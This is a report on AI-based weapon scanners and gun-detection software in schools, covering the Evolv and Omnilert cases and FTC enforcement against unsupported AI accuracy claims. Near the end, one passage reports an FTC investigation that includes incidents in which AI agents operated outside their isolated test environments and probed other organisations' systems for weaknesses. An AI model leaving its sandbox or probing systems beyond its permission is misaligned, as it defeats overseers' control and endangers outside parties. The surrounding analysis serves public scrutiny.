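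In the hypothetical school where pupils bring a weapon on 20 entries a year, a scanner that detects 90% of weapons finds 18 and one that detects 60% finds 12. But the school doesn't know there were 20, because a pupil who gets a knife past the door may never take it out. If the scanner finds 12, the school can't tell whether it caught nearly all the weapons or only half. Companies have the same problem with security software. If a company knows of no breach, its software may have stopped every attacker, nobody may have attacked, or an intruder may still be inside.

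The economist George Akerlof explained what happens to a market when buyers can't judge quality in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), named after American slang for a bad used car. Suppose half the scanners on sale are good ones that cost $100,000 to make and are worth $120,000 to a school. The other half are poor ones that cost $40,000 to make and are worth $50,000. The sellers know which is which, but the schools don't, so a school will pay at most the average value, $85,000. Makers of good scanners can't cover their costs at that price and leave the market. Schools then realise that only poor scanners remain and pay no more than $50,000, though they would have paid up to $120,000 for a scanner they knew was good.

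Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, applied this argument to computer security in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). In a 2006 article, Anderson and Tyler Moore added that buyers have no reason to pay more for protection they can't measure, so sellers have little reason to invest in it. Akerlof thought guarantees could help such a market, but a guarantee against missed weapons pays out only if someone discovers the miss.

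In *The Market for Silver Bullets* (2008), Ian Grigg argued that sellers of security products, like buyers, may not know how good the products are. A car dealer can drive the car, but a security company learns how well its product works only when attackers test it, and attackers who succeed hide it. Grigg argued that if neither side knows, buyers copy each other, because a manager can more easily defend a purchase after a breach if everyone else bought the same product.

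Evolv's history fits both accounts. After a 2021 field test, the company released a 25-page report but withheld a 52-page version showing that its scanner detected only 58% of knives, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*. Evolv therefore knew of a weakness that its customers didn't know about, but it probably couldn't know the scanner's miss rate at any particular school.

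Prices are harder to reconcile with Akerlof's model, in which wary buyers refuse to pay for quality they can't verify. Maryland's schools reported paying about $100,000 for a scanner with AI, nearly six times the price of a simpler walk-through detector. Some may have paid for shorter queues, but a buyer who paid that much for better detection presumably believed the seller. Competition can also make detection worse. Customers notice false alarms and queues, and a less sensitive setting reduces both, so a scanner that misses more weapons may sell better.

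Debate Security, an industry forum, interviewed more than 100 people, including buyers, sellers and regulators, for a 2020 report on whether cybersecurity had become a market for lemons. About nine in ten saw a problem with how well security technology works, though the interviewees weren't a random sample.

Users of AI security tools seem more satisfied. ISC2, a non-profit body that certifies security professionals, surveyed 436 of them in 2025. About 30% said their organisations had adopted AI security tools, and 70% of those reported that the tools had made their teams more effective. Their opinions are better evidence than marketing material because they have used the products. But they would notice saved time much sooner than missed attacks, and the survey didn't compare their experience with what sellers had promised.

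### From a frightening incident to a four-year contract

Schools often shop for weapon detectors after an attack, when parents want quick action. After the fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025, the district installed Evolv scanners there and then in its other high schools. The school already had Omnilert's camera software, but it can't detect a gun under clothing, so adding scanners was reasonable. However, a district under that pressure has little time to run the hundreds of trials needed to establish how often a scanner misses weapons.

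A sales demonstration is a poor substitute for those trials. A scanner that misses one weapon in five has an 11% chance of detecting a pistol every time a salesperson carries it through in ten attempts, a result that would probably impress the audience. The salesperson also chooses the weapon, the sensitivity setting and what else is in the bag.

Buyers can also ask other customers. Evolv told NBC Chicago that it has "consistently encouraged customers to independently test technologies" and to speak with other users. Both are useful, but while other schools can accurately describe false alarms, queues and repairs, they don't know how many weapons their systems missed. Ten satisfied schools are therefore little better evidence of the detection rate than one, and buyers who rely on them behave much as Grigg predicted.

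Designation under the SAFETY Act mainly limits lawsuits over anti-terrorism products, but it can look like independent proof that a product works. Congress passed the act in 2002 out of concern that the threat of lawsuits would keep companies from selling these products. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an attack was an act of terrorism, victims can sue the seller over the product but not the school or stadium that used it. The seller's liability is capped at an amount of insurance that the department sets in advance. A stadium has good reason to want this protection, but the protection wouldn't apply to a school stabbing that wasn't terrorism.

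The Department of Homeland Security reviews the seller's evidence that a product works, along with questions such as how large the legal risk is and whether the seller would withhold the product without protection from it. A higher level of approval, called certification, also requires the department to conclude that the product will perform as intended and conform to the seller's specifications. But the law sets no minimum detection rate, and neither level requires the seller to publish its product's detection rate.

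The Kansas City Defender reports that Evolv's scanner and Omnilert's software both have a DHS SAFETY Act designation. Evolv's bag scanner received one in June 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* (2026). Evolv Technology (2026) lists the possible loss of its scanner's designation as a business risk, which suggests that customers value the designation, whether as legal protection or as a mark of quality.

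Lawmakers have made SAFETY Act designation a condition for funding. In 2024, the Kansas legislature approved up to $5 million in grants for gun detection software in schools, the Associated Press reported. Eligible products had to have the designation and meet several other conditions, such as being in use in at least 30 states. Only ZeroEyes met them all, and it had promoted the criteria to the lawmakers. Governor Laura Kelly vetoed the conditions, which would have ruled out competitors without requiring any vendor to show a detection rate.

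Grants also reduce what a school pays. The US Justice Department's School Violence Prevention Program covers up to 75% of approved costs, so a school might pay only $25,000 of its own money for a $100,000 scanner. This plausibly gives the school less reason to demand evidence before buying, but no study appears to have measured the effect for AI detectors.

Evolv says its customers typically sign four-year contracts. In 2024 Baltimore's public school system signed a four-year, $5.46 million deal for Evolv scanners while the FTC was investigating the company's marketing, according to Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing*. Evolv had disclosed the inquiry in October 2023, so the district could have known about it.

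An open investigation doesn't prove wrongdoing, and a district that thinks its pupils are in danger may not want to wait for the outcome. But Baltimore could have asked for a shorter contract, or for the right to leave if the regulator found the claims unsupported. It signed too late to qualify for the right to cancel that the FTC later obtained for some schools. The purchase shows that a public investigation doesn't necessarily stop a sale. Whether a false claim caused this sale is unknown, because the claims the district relied on aren't public.

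### What happens after installation

The seller's price may be a small part of the cost. Evolv advertised labour costs 70% below those of metal detectors, but KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that Utah's Granite School District faced costs of $250,000 a year for security staff to run its scanners, on top of $280,000 for a four-year lease. Over the full lease, staff would account for $1 million of the $1.28 million total.

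These figures don't disprove Evolv's claim, since metal detectors need staff too. But if the claim held in Granite, staffing metal detectors there would cost about $833,000 a year. A district could check that figure before signing a contract by asking a security company for a quote.

Neighbouring Salt Lake City used Evolv scanners at its high schools for a year, and then its school board voted not to continue the staffing. The following year only one high school had scanners, run by its existing employees. The district's spending fell, but those employees had less time for other work. Neither district appears to have cut guards because it trusted the scanners.

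It is harder to document how false alarms affect the sensitivity setting. After the school stabbing in Utica, officials raised the setting and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%, according to the FTC. But schools also have a reason to lower it, because false alarms make pupils late and lead to complaints every morning, while a missed knife may never be discovered. It isn't publicly known how often schools lower the setting.

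Granite instead made pupils put their Chromebook laptops on a conveyor, which prevents false alarms without lowering the sensitivity. But a school that needs a conveyor loses some of the convenience that Evolv advertised.

A school that trusts a detector might also drop other safeguards, which could be dangerous, but in most known cases schools have kept them. Hempfield kept its older detectors during its Wi-Fi trial, and Baltimore County kept its safety staff, school police officers and secure entrances when it bought Omnilert. The effect on budgets is more certain, because money committed to a scanner can't be spent on anything else.

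Frequent false alarms may teach staff to ignore a detector, as Axelsson feared. Staff can also trust an alarm too much, as happened in Baltimore County's schools after one of Omnilert's thousands of false or harmless alerts.

### The false alarm at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, four teenagers were outside Kenwood High School after football practice, and one was holding a crisp packet. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) sets out the evening's events:

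| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

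Police drew their guns about 17 minutes after the officials had cancelled the alert. They ordered the four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, according to the teenagers' legal complaint.

Omnilert's own reviewers had already missed the mistake. An Omnilert spokesperson said the reviewers verified the image because it "closely resembled a gun being held", according to a news report that the police union branch FOP Lodge 4 reposted. They then forwarded it to the school system's safety team, which recognised the error within two minutes.

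The Baltimore Banner, citing the state inspector general's investigation, reports that by then the alert had gone to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police. Most of them received it only for information. The principal followed the link in a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. The principal didn't notice the cancellation until after speaking with police, who had already cleared the grounds. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could lead a user to overlook the cancellation message.

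The school system said it had trained administrators in person before switching Omnilert on. The inspector general couldn't confirm this because the school system provided no attendance records. The inspector general's office recommended training twice a year, reconsidering how many people receive alerts, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The school system accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained administrators and police in November 2025.

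Omnilert blamed the error on the lighting on the packet and other features of the image, while the inspector general said the software had reacted to the position and angle of the pupil's hand. The inspector general also found no bias, reasoning that the software doesn't consider race. But software that doesn't use race as an input can still make more mistakes about some racial groups than others. Comparing false alarm rates between groups would test for this.

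The four teenagers, all Black, sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the teenagers. The teenagers accuse Omnilert of negligence and the police of an unlawful stop and search. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their allegation that officials used the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts".

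The school system had a procedure under which its safety team decided whether to call the police. The dispute is likely to depend on whether that procedure was adequate and whether staff knew it. The teenagers want damages and an order barring the county from using Omnilert or similar systems until it improves how it checks alerts, passes on cancellations and trains staff. No court has ruled on their claims.

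Nothing made public so far shows that an inflated sales claim led the principal to trust the alert. The case does show how much harm a false alarm can do when a buyer sends out alerts before its own staff have checked them. Fewer than 1% of the county's alerts required a call to the police. If the seller had provided a similar figure from earlier customers, the county would have had a strong reason to send each alert to its safety team first and to the other recipients only after it was confirmed.

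### The buyers' defence

Granite called its scanners an "effective deterrent" and saw a strong correlation between their introduction and a drop in weapons brought to school. Even an inaccurate scanner can deter pupils if they expect it to catch them. A parent at one of Granite's schools told KSL that pupils now know it won't be easy to get a weapon through. Another parent said that anything could get in if pupils held their backpacks lower or differently. If pupils come to believe that too, the deterrent will weaken.

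Research on ordinary metal detectors gives the deterrence argument some support. In a 1992 survey of New York City high school pupils, 7.8% of those at schools with metal detectors said they had carried a weapon inside the building, compared with 13.6% at schools without them. But pupils may have answered dishonestly, and the schools may have differed in other ways. In 2011 Abigail Hankin, Marci Hertz and Thomas Simon reviewed 15 years of research and found too little evidence to say whether metal detectors made pupils safer.

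Granite's correlation is weaker evidence, since other changes at its schools could also have reduced weapon carrying. Scanner results alone can't show whether the scanners work, because a seller can present a rise in weapons found as successful detection and a fall as successful deterrence. A district could learn more by surveying pupils anonymously before and after installation and comparing the answers with those from schools that don't yet have scanners.

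Buyers can also point to weapons that the systems have found. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Reports Rapid Growth Across Education, Stadium Security* (2025) mentions several firearms intercepted in schools. Julian Jones, a Baltimore County councilman who had asked for a review of Omnilert, said the school system and police showed him examples of Omnilert helping to "prevent bad outcomes". Stopping even one shooting could justify the cost of many scanners, but a count of weapons found doesn't show whether a cheaper detector would have found them too.

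It is hard to judge value from such a count, as Rockford, Illinois, shows. According to NBC Chicago, the school district spent more than $2.5 million on Evolv scanners at five high schools, and its data showed that they found five knives and repeatedly gave false alarms on items such as laptops. That is about $500,000 per knife. The figure will fall if the scanners find more weapons in later years, and it leaves out any weapons that pupils decided not to bring because of the scanners. A fair comparison would need the results and full cost of simpler detectors at similar schools.

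Buyers also hope for shorter queues, but the Granite parent who felt reassured by the scanners said the wait had sometimes made her children late to class. Stadium visitors tend to carry phones and keys instead of laptops and binders, so a scanner may well screen them faster than it screens pupils. A school therefore shouldn't expect to match a stadium's screening speed, even if the stadium measured it accurately.

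### Sales after enforcement

Evolv settled with the FTC in November 2024 without admitting wrongdoing, and its sales kept growing. SecurityInfoWatch reports that revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was 57% higher than a year earlier. Evolv Technology (2026) reports revenue of $43.8 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 34%, and 70 new customers, the most in any quarter for two years.

Evolv's 34% revenue growth overstates how fast customers' use of its scanners is growing. Almost 60% of the increase came from product sales, as more customers bought the hardware instead of renting it. Sales let Evolv record more revenue at the start of a contract. Annual recurring revenue, which covers continuing subscriptions and services, grew by 20%. Even this measure is slow to reflect dissatisfaction, because Evolv counts customers until their contracts end, including those that have already decided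 not to renew.

The growth shows that enforcement didn't destroy demand for the scanners, but it doesn't show why customers bought them. Some may have believed the old claims, while others may have tested the product, read the settlement and still found it useful. About 60% of the units ordered in the second quarter of 2026 were for existing customers. Repeat orders are better evidence of satisfaction than first purchases, but even these customers can judge queues and false alarms far better than they can judge how many weapons the scanners miss.

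Renewals will be a further test. Schools that signed four-year contracts in the period covered by the right to cancel, April 2022 to June 2023, must decide in 2026 and 2027 whether to keep their scanners.

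## The FTC's requirement of evidence for AI claims

Buyers can rarely measure how many threats a product misses, so it matters whether the seller has measured this. The FTC's requirement that sellers have evidence for their claims comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices".

### The test for deception

The FTC set out the test for deception in a letter to Congress (FTC, 1983). A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer who is acting reasonably and if it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the customer buys or does.

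The FTC only has to show that a claim is likely to mislead, so it doesn't need to find a school that believed it. It considers the whole advertisement, including what it implies or leaves out. Accurate details in the text may not correct a false headline, because many readers only glance at the headline. A seller that advertises "99% detection" in large type and explains in a footnote that it tested only pistols could still be liable.

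If reasonable customers could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Sellers aren't responsible for unreasonable interpretations, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. When a seller addresses a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. It would judge a drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know. A security engineer may know that a detection rate from a laboratory rarely holds on a real network, but a school principal may not, so a figure that is acceptable in a technical paper could mislead in a brochure for schools.

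The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, and it usually presumes the same of claims about safety, cost or how well a product works. Almost any stated detection rate would therefore be presumed material. When materiality is in doubt, the FTC can cite as evidence that a product with the advertised feature costs more than a comparable one without it.

The FTC generally doesn't pursue puffery, but context can turn praise into a factual claim. The agency rejected a puffery defence from a company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase added weight to the exaggerated claims around it.

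The FTC is also more cautious about suing over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, since their sellers depend on repeat customers and have little reason to lie. Weapons scanners are expensive, rarely bought and hard to judge, so this caution wouldn't apply to them.

### How much evidence a seller needs

An objective claim about a product implies that the seller has a reasonable basis for it. Under a 1984 FTC policy, a seller who lacks that basis breaks the law even if the claim later turns out to be true. Evidence gathered later can still help the seller, because the FTC may decide not to sue over a true claim or accept a narrower order.

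A seller who claims a certain kind of support in an advertisement, for example by writing "tests prove," must have at least that support. Otherwise, the amount of evidence the seller needs depends on six factors. The table applies these factors to a claim that a scanner detects a stated percentage of the weapons brought into a school.

| Factor | Weapons scanner in a school |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | A specific percentage, which only measurement can support |
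| Product | Safety equipment whose misses the buyer can't see |
| Consequences if the claim is false | A missed weapon could lead to deaths |
| Benefits if the claim is true | Schools could choose the scanner that finds more weapons |
| Cost of the evidence | Hundreds of trials with test weapons |
| Evidence that experts consider reasonable | Varied weapons and bags, tested at the setting that schools use |

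The FTC can require less evidence when a claim would be useful to buyers and expensive to test. If only a $10 million study could support a useful and probably true claim, requiring the study would keep the information from buyers. A scanner maker can't easily argue for a lower requirement on these grounds, because testing a scanner with hundreds of walk-throughs costs little compared with a contract such as Baltimore's $5.46 million deal.

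The policy sets no minimum number of trials. This has allowed the FTC to apply it to products that nobody foresaw in 1984, but a seller can't be sure in advance how much evidence will be enough.

### Two invented claims

Suppose a company advertises that its scanner brings "next-generation peace of mind" to schools. No test could prove this true or false, and a school official wouldn't mistake it for a measurable claim, so it is puffery and needs no evidence. But if the slogan appears above a photograph of a guard lifting a small knife from a backpack, a reasonable official might conclude that the scanner finds small knives, and the company would need evidence for that implied claim.

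The company also advertises that the scanner "detects 99% of weapons". This is an explicit claim about how well a safety product works, so the FTC would presume it is material. The company's only evidence is a test in which its staff carried a pistol through the scanner 200 times and set off 198 alarms.

The test supports a statement that the scanner detected a pistol in 198 of 200 trials. It doesn't support the advertised claim, because officials would reasonably take "weapons" to include knives, which the company never tested. Even for pistols, the true miss rate could be as high as 3.6%. If the company used a setting at which half of all pupils would set off an alarm, omitting this could also mislead buyers.

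The company might test the scanner on knives after the FTC starts asking questions and find that it does detect 99% of them. Even so, the company would have made the claim without evidence. The FTC could then drop the matter but wouldn't have to.

### Operation AI Comply

The FTC announced five cases on 25 September 2024 under the name Operation AI Comply (FTC, 2024). The cases showed that the FTC would apply its existing rules to AI, although none concerned a security product. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books".

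DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits, and to stop claiming without evidence that it could replace a professional service.

Three other cases concerned businesses that sold online shops or training with promises of income from AI. The FTC alleged that one of them, Ascend Ecom, defrauded customers of at least $25 million. Werner (2024) reports in an August 2025 update to *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* that the operators of all three were banned from similar schemes and had to give up assets for refunds.

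The last case was against Rytr, whose AI writing assistant could produce customer reviews. The FTC accused Rytr of giving its subscribers the means to mislead others with fake reviews, not of misleading the subscribers themselves. The commissioners approved this case three to two and the other four unanimously. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) considered those four typical of the FTC's past work.

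The theory behind the Rytr case, which lawyers call "means and instrumentalities", can also apply to marketing material. If a scanner maker writes a brochure with an untested detection rate and a distributor gives it to schools, the maker can be liable along with the distributor. Fleischaker reports that the FTC has recently charged companies that supplied others with deceptive marketing material about AI.

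Most buyers of security products are organisations. Fleischaker notes that the FTC's requirement of evidence applies even when the buyer is a sophisticated business. This makes sense partly because business buyers may build the product into something they sell to the public.

### IntelliVision's face recognition software

IntelliVision, a Californian company, sold face recognition software to equipment manufacturers, integrators and other large customers. Its parent company built the software into home security panels that residents could unlock with their faces. The FTC's *Complaint* against IntelliVision challenged four main claims, some of which had been on the company's website since late 2018.

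| IntelliVision's claim | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | The software wasn't among the 100 best in NIST's tests in December 2023, judged by how often it failed to match photographs of the same person |
| Trained on millions of faces | IntelliVision used images of about 100,000 people and made altered copies of them |
| "Zero gender or racial bias" | IntelliVision had no tests to support this, and its error rates in NIST's tests differed by sex and region of birth |
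| A photo or video can't fool the system | IntelliVision's tests were insufficient for such an absolute claim |

NIST's results contradicted IntelliVision's claim about its rank. A rank outside the top 100 doesn't necessarily mean the software was poor, because NIST tests hundreds of programs and many have similar error rates. The company's training claim was harder to check from outside. Altered copies of images can help software handle new angles and lighting, but they don't add new people to the training data.

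Ferguson, then a commissioner, wrote that unequal error rates across groups are only one possible definition of bias and that the FTC wasn't choosing among definitions. But IntelliVision hadn't defined the word in its claim, so it needed evidence for every reasonable reading, including that error rates were equal. The same reasoning could apply to a security company that advertises "98% accuracy" without saying what the figure measures. If buyers could reasonably take it to be a detection rate, the company would need evidence for that reading too.

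IntelliVision settled in December 2024 without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC received no public comments and made the order final in January 2025 by a 5–0 vote. The FTC's *Decision and Order* lasts 20 years and required no payment. It requires the company to have competent and reliable testing before it makes claims about accuracy, bias or resistance to trickery. IntelliVision must document how many images and different people each test included, how it altered the images, and any information that contradicts the results.

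### Workado's detector of AI-written text

Workado sold a tool that was supposed to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate and trained on "blog posts, Wikipedia, essays, and more". For about a year it also offered an unlimited-use version for $49 a month.

According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Workado, the company hadn't built, trained or tested the model inside the tool. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took the 98.3% from the students' results on academic text, although it sold the tool mainly for marketing and other everyday writing. It also advertised that the tool worked on text from Claude and Bard, which the students hadn't used in training.

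The students had also published results for non-academic text, in the same place as the figure Workado advertised. Their best accuracy on that text was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The 53.2% is a detection rate, but the FTC called it an "accuracy rate" when it announced the case in April 2025. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, quotes Chris Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, as saying the product did "no better than a coin toss". That is fair for a user who submits only AI-written text, the case the complaint describes, but too harsh for the tool as a whole, even though it fell far short of 98.3%. If half the texts in the students' test were AI-written and both figures come from that test, the model was right about roughly 96% of the human-written ones, whereas a coin toss would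 wrongly flag half of them.

Workado also settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC made the order final in August 2025 by a vote of 3–0. Under the terms proposed that April, the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) lasts 20 years, requires no payment and bars claims about how well such a tool works unless Workado has reliable evidence. The company must keep its test data, along with records of how it avoided overlap between training and test data and why the test data suit the way customers will use the product. These requirements address several faults that Arp and colleagues found in academic tests of security detectors.

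Workado also had to email its subscribers a notice that included the sentence "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims." The notice gave customers a reason to reconsider the tool but did not offer them a refund.

### Why many orders carry no money

For decades, the FTC used Section 13(b) of the FTC Act to sue companies in federal court and obtain refunds for their customers. In April 2021, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that this section allows courts to order a company to stop illegal conduct but not to repay money. The ruling overturned an order for about $1.27 billion against a payday lending business.

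The FTC can still obtain refunds by a longer route. It must first win an order through its own administrative process, then show in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This is easier to show for a company that invented its test results than for one that read too much into a real test.

The FTC can also seek money when a company breaks one of its specific rules. One rule covers the sale of business opportunities, such as the online shops in Operation AI Comply, but no comparable rule covers claims about detection rates. A company can agree to pay in a settlement, as DoNotPay did, but it has less reason to agree when the FTC would need years to force it to pay.

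A company that makes untested claims faces most of its financial risk after an FTC order is final. When it settled with IntelliVision, the FTC noted that each violation of a final order could cost up to $51,744. A company that has never been under an order can often advertise an untested figure for years, keep the revenue and lose only the right to repeat the claim. Legal fees, bad publicity and years of record-keeping deter companies somewhat, but they don't compensate a school that bought a scanner because of an untested claim.

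Competitors can also challenge advertising before the National Advertising Division (NAD), the advertising industry's own review body. Its decisions have no legal force, but Fleischaker notes that they are public and that regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers can cite them. NAD has criticised AI advertising for basing productivity claims on users' perceptions instead of measurements. A seller could face this objection if it asked analysts how much time its agent saved them and then advertised their estimates as hours saved. The FTC doesn't have to follow NAD, so a favourable decision doesn't protect a company from a lawsuit.

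### Enforcement since 2025

The FTC has kept bringing AI-washing cases under Ferguson, who became its chair in 2025. In August 2025, for example, it sued Air AI over claims about how much customers could earn with its conversational AI product. Ferguson told the Senate in April 2026 that the agency was encouraging growth in AI by "targeting bad actors who undermine innovation through deception". Mufarrige argued similarly in the Workado case that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate companies to reach customers.

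The FTC has pulled back from cases about what customers might do with an AI tool. Ferguson had voted against the Rytr settlement in 2024, and on 22 December 2025 the agency set aside the resulting order. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, it concluded that the alleged facts didn't violate Section 5. It also found that the order didn't benefit consumers and placed an undue burden on AI innovation. This was the agency's first action under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which requires a review of all its final orders. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the agency's objection to condemning a tool "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

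The Rytr decision offers little reassurance to companies that exaggerate what their products can do, because the case wasn't about that kind of claim. The law firm Wiggin and Dana notes that on the same day, the FTC promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about their AI's abilities.

EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, supported the Workado settlement but urged the FTC to go further and treat such practices as unfair as well as deceptive. The FTC could then act against a harmful product even if the seller had described it accurately, but it would have to prove substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid. In the Rytr case, Ferguson argued that the agency had stretched this injury requirement and could discourage innovation.

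In July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposal to apply the deception test to AI systems' answers. The proposed policy statement concerns companies that steer their systems' outputs towards undisclosed ideological goals. The FTC argues that consumers expect AI systems to aim for accuracy, so secretly prioritizing another goal could deceive them. The *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies this argument even to a company trying to comply with a state law, such as Colorado's AI act. A company might avoid liability by disclosing its system's aims.

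Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments* (2026) argue that Section 5 covers a company's claims about its product, not the output of an expressive product. The three organisations approve of the Workado and IntelliVision cases because both concerned claims about what a product could do. They also note that the FTC cites no survey or complaint data on what consumers expect, even though it demands evidence from sellers. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) likewise supports the Workado and DoNotPay cases but complains that the FTC's proposal doesn't identify any false advertisement.

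The FTC's argument is strongest against a company that promises neutral answers and secretly trains its system to favour one side, which would be deceptive under the existing test. It is weaker against a company that only calls its chatbot helpful, because the FTC would have to show that consumers take this as a promise of accuracy above all else. The dispute matters less for security detectors. A bag either contains a knife or doesn't, so a court can judge an accuracy claim without deciding which opinions are correct. The comment period ended on 31 July 2026. Even a final policy statement would only explain how the FTC interprets the law, without creating new legal duties.

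The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. A spokesperson confirmed this on 30 September but declined to say more, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports that the investigation also covers METR, which evaluates AI models for safety. The investigation reportedly concerns how the companies control their AI agents and handle consumers' data, as well as incidents in which agents operated outside their isolated test environments and probed other organisations' systems for weaknesses.

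This investigation may end without the FTC bringing a case. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the FTC could also enforce the safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House that week. If a developer promised a safeguard and didn't provide it, the FTC could treat the promise as a deceptive claim about the product.

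## The FTC's case against the weapons scanner maker Evolv

The FTC sued Evolv in federal court in Massachusetts on 26 November 2024, applying its requirement of evidence to a school safety product. Evolv's chief financial officer had signed a settlement two months earlier, and the FTC filed it with the complaint. All five commissioners voted to bring the case, and a judge signed the settlement order on 5 December. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

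### What Evolv promised

According to the FTC, Evolv advertised that its Express scanner would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. It also claimed that Express was faster and more accurate than a metal detector and cut labour costs by 70%. DataGuidance reports that Evolv marketed the scanner as using "proven artificial intelligence" to spot threats. Schools made up half of Evolv's business, and more than 800 schools in 40 states had its scanners, according to the complaint.

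Evolv insisted that Express was a "weapons detection" system and not a metal detector. The FTC alleged that Express's electromagnetic fields detect only metal and that harmless metal objects can set off its alarm. In a passage of the complaint quoted by EFF, a digital rights organisation, the FTC called Evolv's label "solely a marketing distinction". EFF took this to mean that Express is fundamentally no different from a metal detector, although two machines that respond only to metal can differ in how much harmless metal they ignore. If the FTC is right, Express would miss a ceramic knife at any setting.

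Records from Dorchester County, Maryland, suggest that the software does ignore some metal. Cera and Koppelman report in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* that the county's scanners raised 33,515 alerts in 145,460 scans over seven months, a rate of 23%, although most people scanned presumably had keys or a phone. Staff confirmed 123 weapons, or one for about every 272 alerts. A school might well accept that workload, but a scanner that stops nearly one person in four doesn't ignore harmless items. An investment fund affiliated with the article's publisher owned Evolv shares, but these figures come from a public records request and are unfavorable to the product.

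### How the scanners performed

The complaint's first count concerned performance. In October 2022, a seven-inch knife reportedly passed through an Express scanner at the school in Utica, New York, and a pupil was later stabbed with it. Officials then raised the sensitivity, which doubled the false alarm rate to 50%, according to Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*. The earlier rate of about 25% was close to the alarm rate in Dorchester County. In a school of 1,000 pupils, guards would have gone from stopping about 250 harmless pupils a day to about 500. The FTC also cited scanners that missed an off-duty police officer's gun but raised an alarm for a pupil's lunchbox.

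A single missed knife contradicts a promise to detect all weapons, but the FTC also alleged more generally that Express didn't reliably detect guns and knives at average settings. Settings that detected more weapons, it alleged, caused too many false alarms to keep the promised advantages over metal detectors. Evolv had implied, "falsely or without adequate substantiation", that customers could avoid this trade-off, according to a passage that Cera and Koppelman quote.

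In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to detect more knives. Higher sensitivity increases false alarms, although the FTC's press release describes the setting as a way to reduce them. Evolv itself warned that the setting would cause more false alarms, would still miss some knives and might require more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts and other ways to divert harmless items by hand. The FTC argued in its complaint, quoted by NBC Chicago, that these options "reduce further the likelihood" of schools getting the benefits Evolv had claimed.

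Evolv's warnings gave schools useful information, but they undercut its advertising. A school that hires more guards and moves laptops onto a conveyor is unlikely to save 70% on labour compared with metal detectors. Evolv could have supported the figure for some customers, such as stadiums whose visitors carry few large metal objects, but then it should have limited the claim to those customers.

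### The test that Evolv called independent

The second count concerned the test that Evolv had advertised as fully independent, although the company allegedly took part in its design and the report. The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, based at the University of Southern Mississippi, ran the test in 2021 at a football stadium in Columbus, Ohio. According to Ferguson, the FTC alleged that Evolv also sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences without disclosing the sponsorship.

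The 52-page version that Evolv withheld described other failures besides the low detection rate for knives. Express missed two very small handguns, as Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* also notes, and it detected certain pistols only 92% of the time, according to Truth in Advertising. The testers concluded that the scanner couldn't detect every knife at the setting they observed. They recommended "full-transparency to potential customers". The university released this version to IPVM by mistake while answering a public records request, and IPVM published it in autumn 2022.

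The FTC could prove this count without establishing Express's true detection rate, because the count concerned who had shaped the test. A seller can reasonably pay for a test and, as participants in MITRE's evaluations do, help set up its own product. But a customer who knew of Evolv's role would have given the report less weight and might have asked what an earlier draft contained.

The test also strengthens the first count. Evolv took part in it before the earliest school contract covered by the settlement began in April 2022, so the company probably already had evidence that Express couldn't detect all weapons. The results apply to one setting at one stadium. A school using a higher setting might have caught more knives, but it would also have had more false alarms.

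### What the order requires

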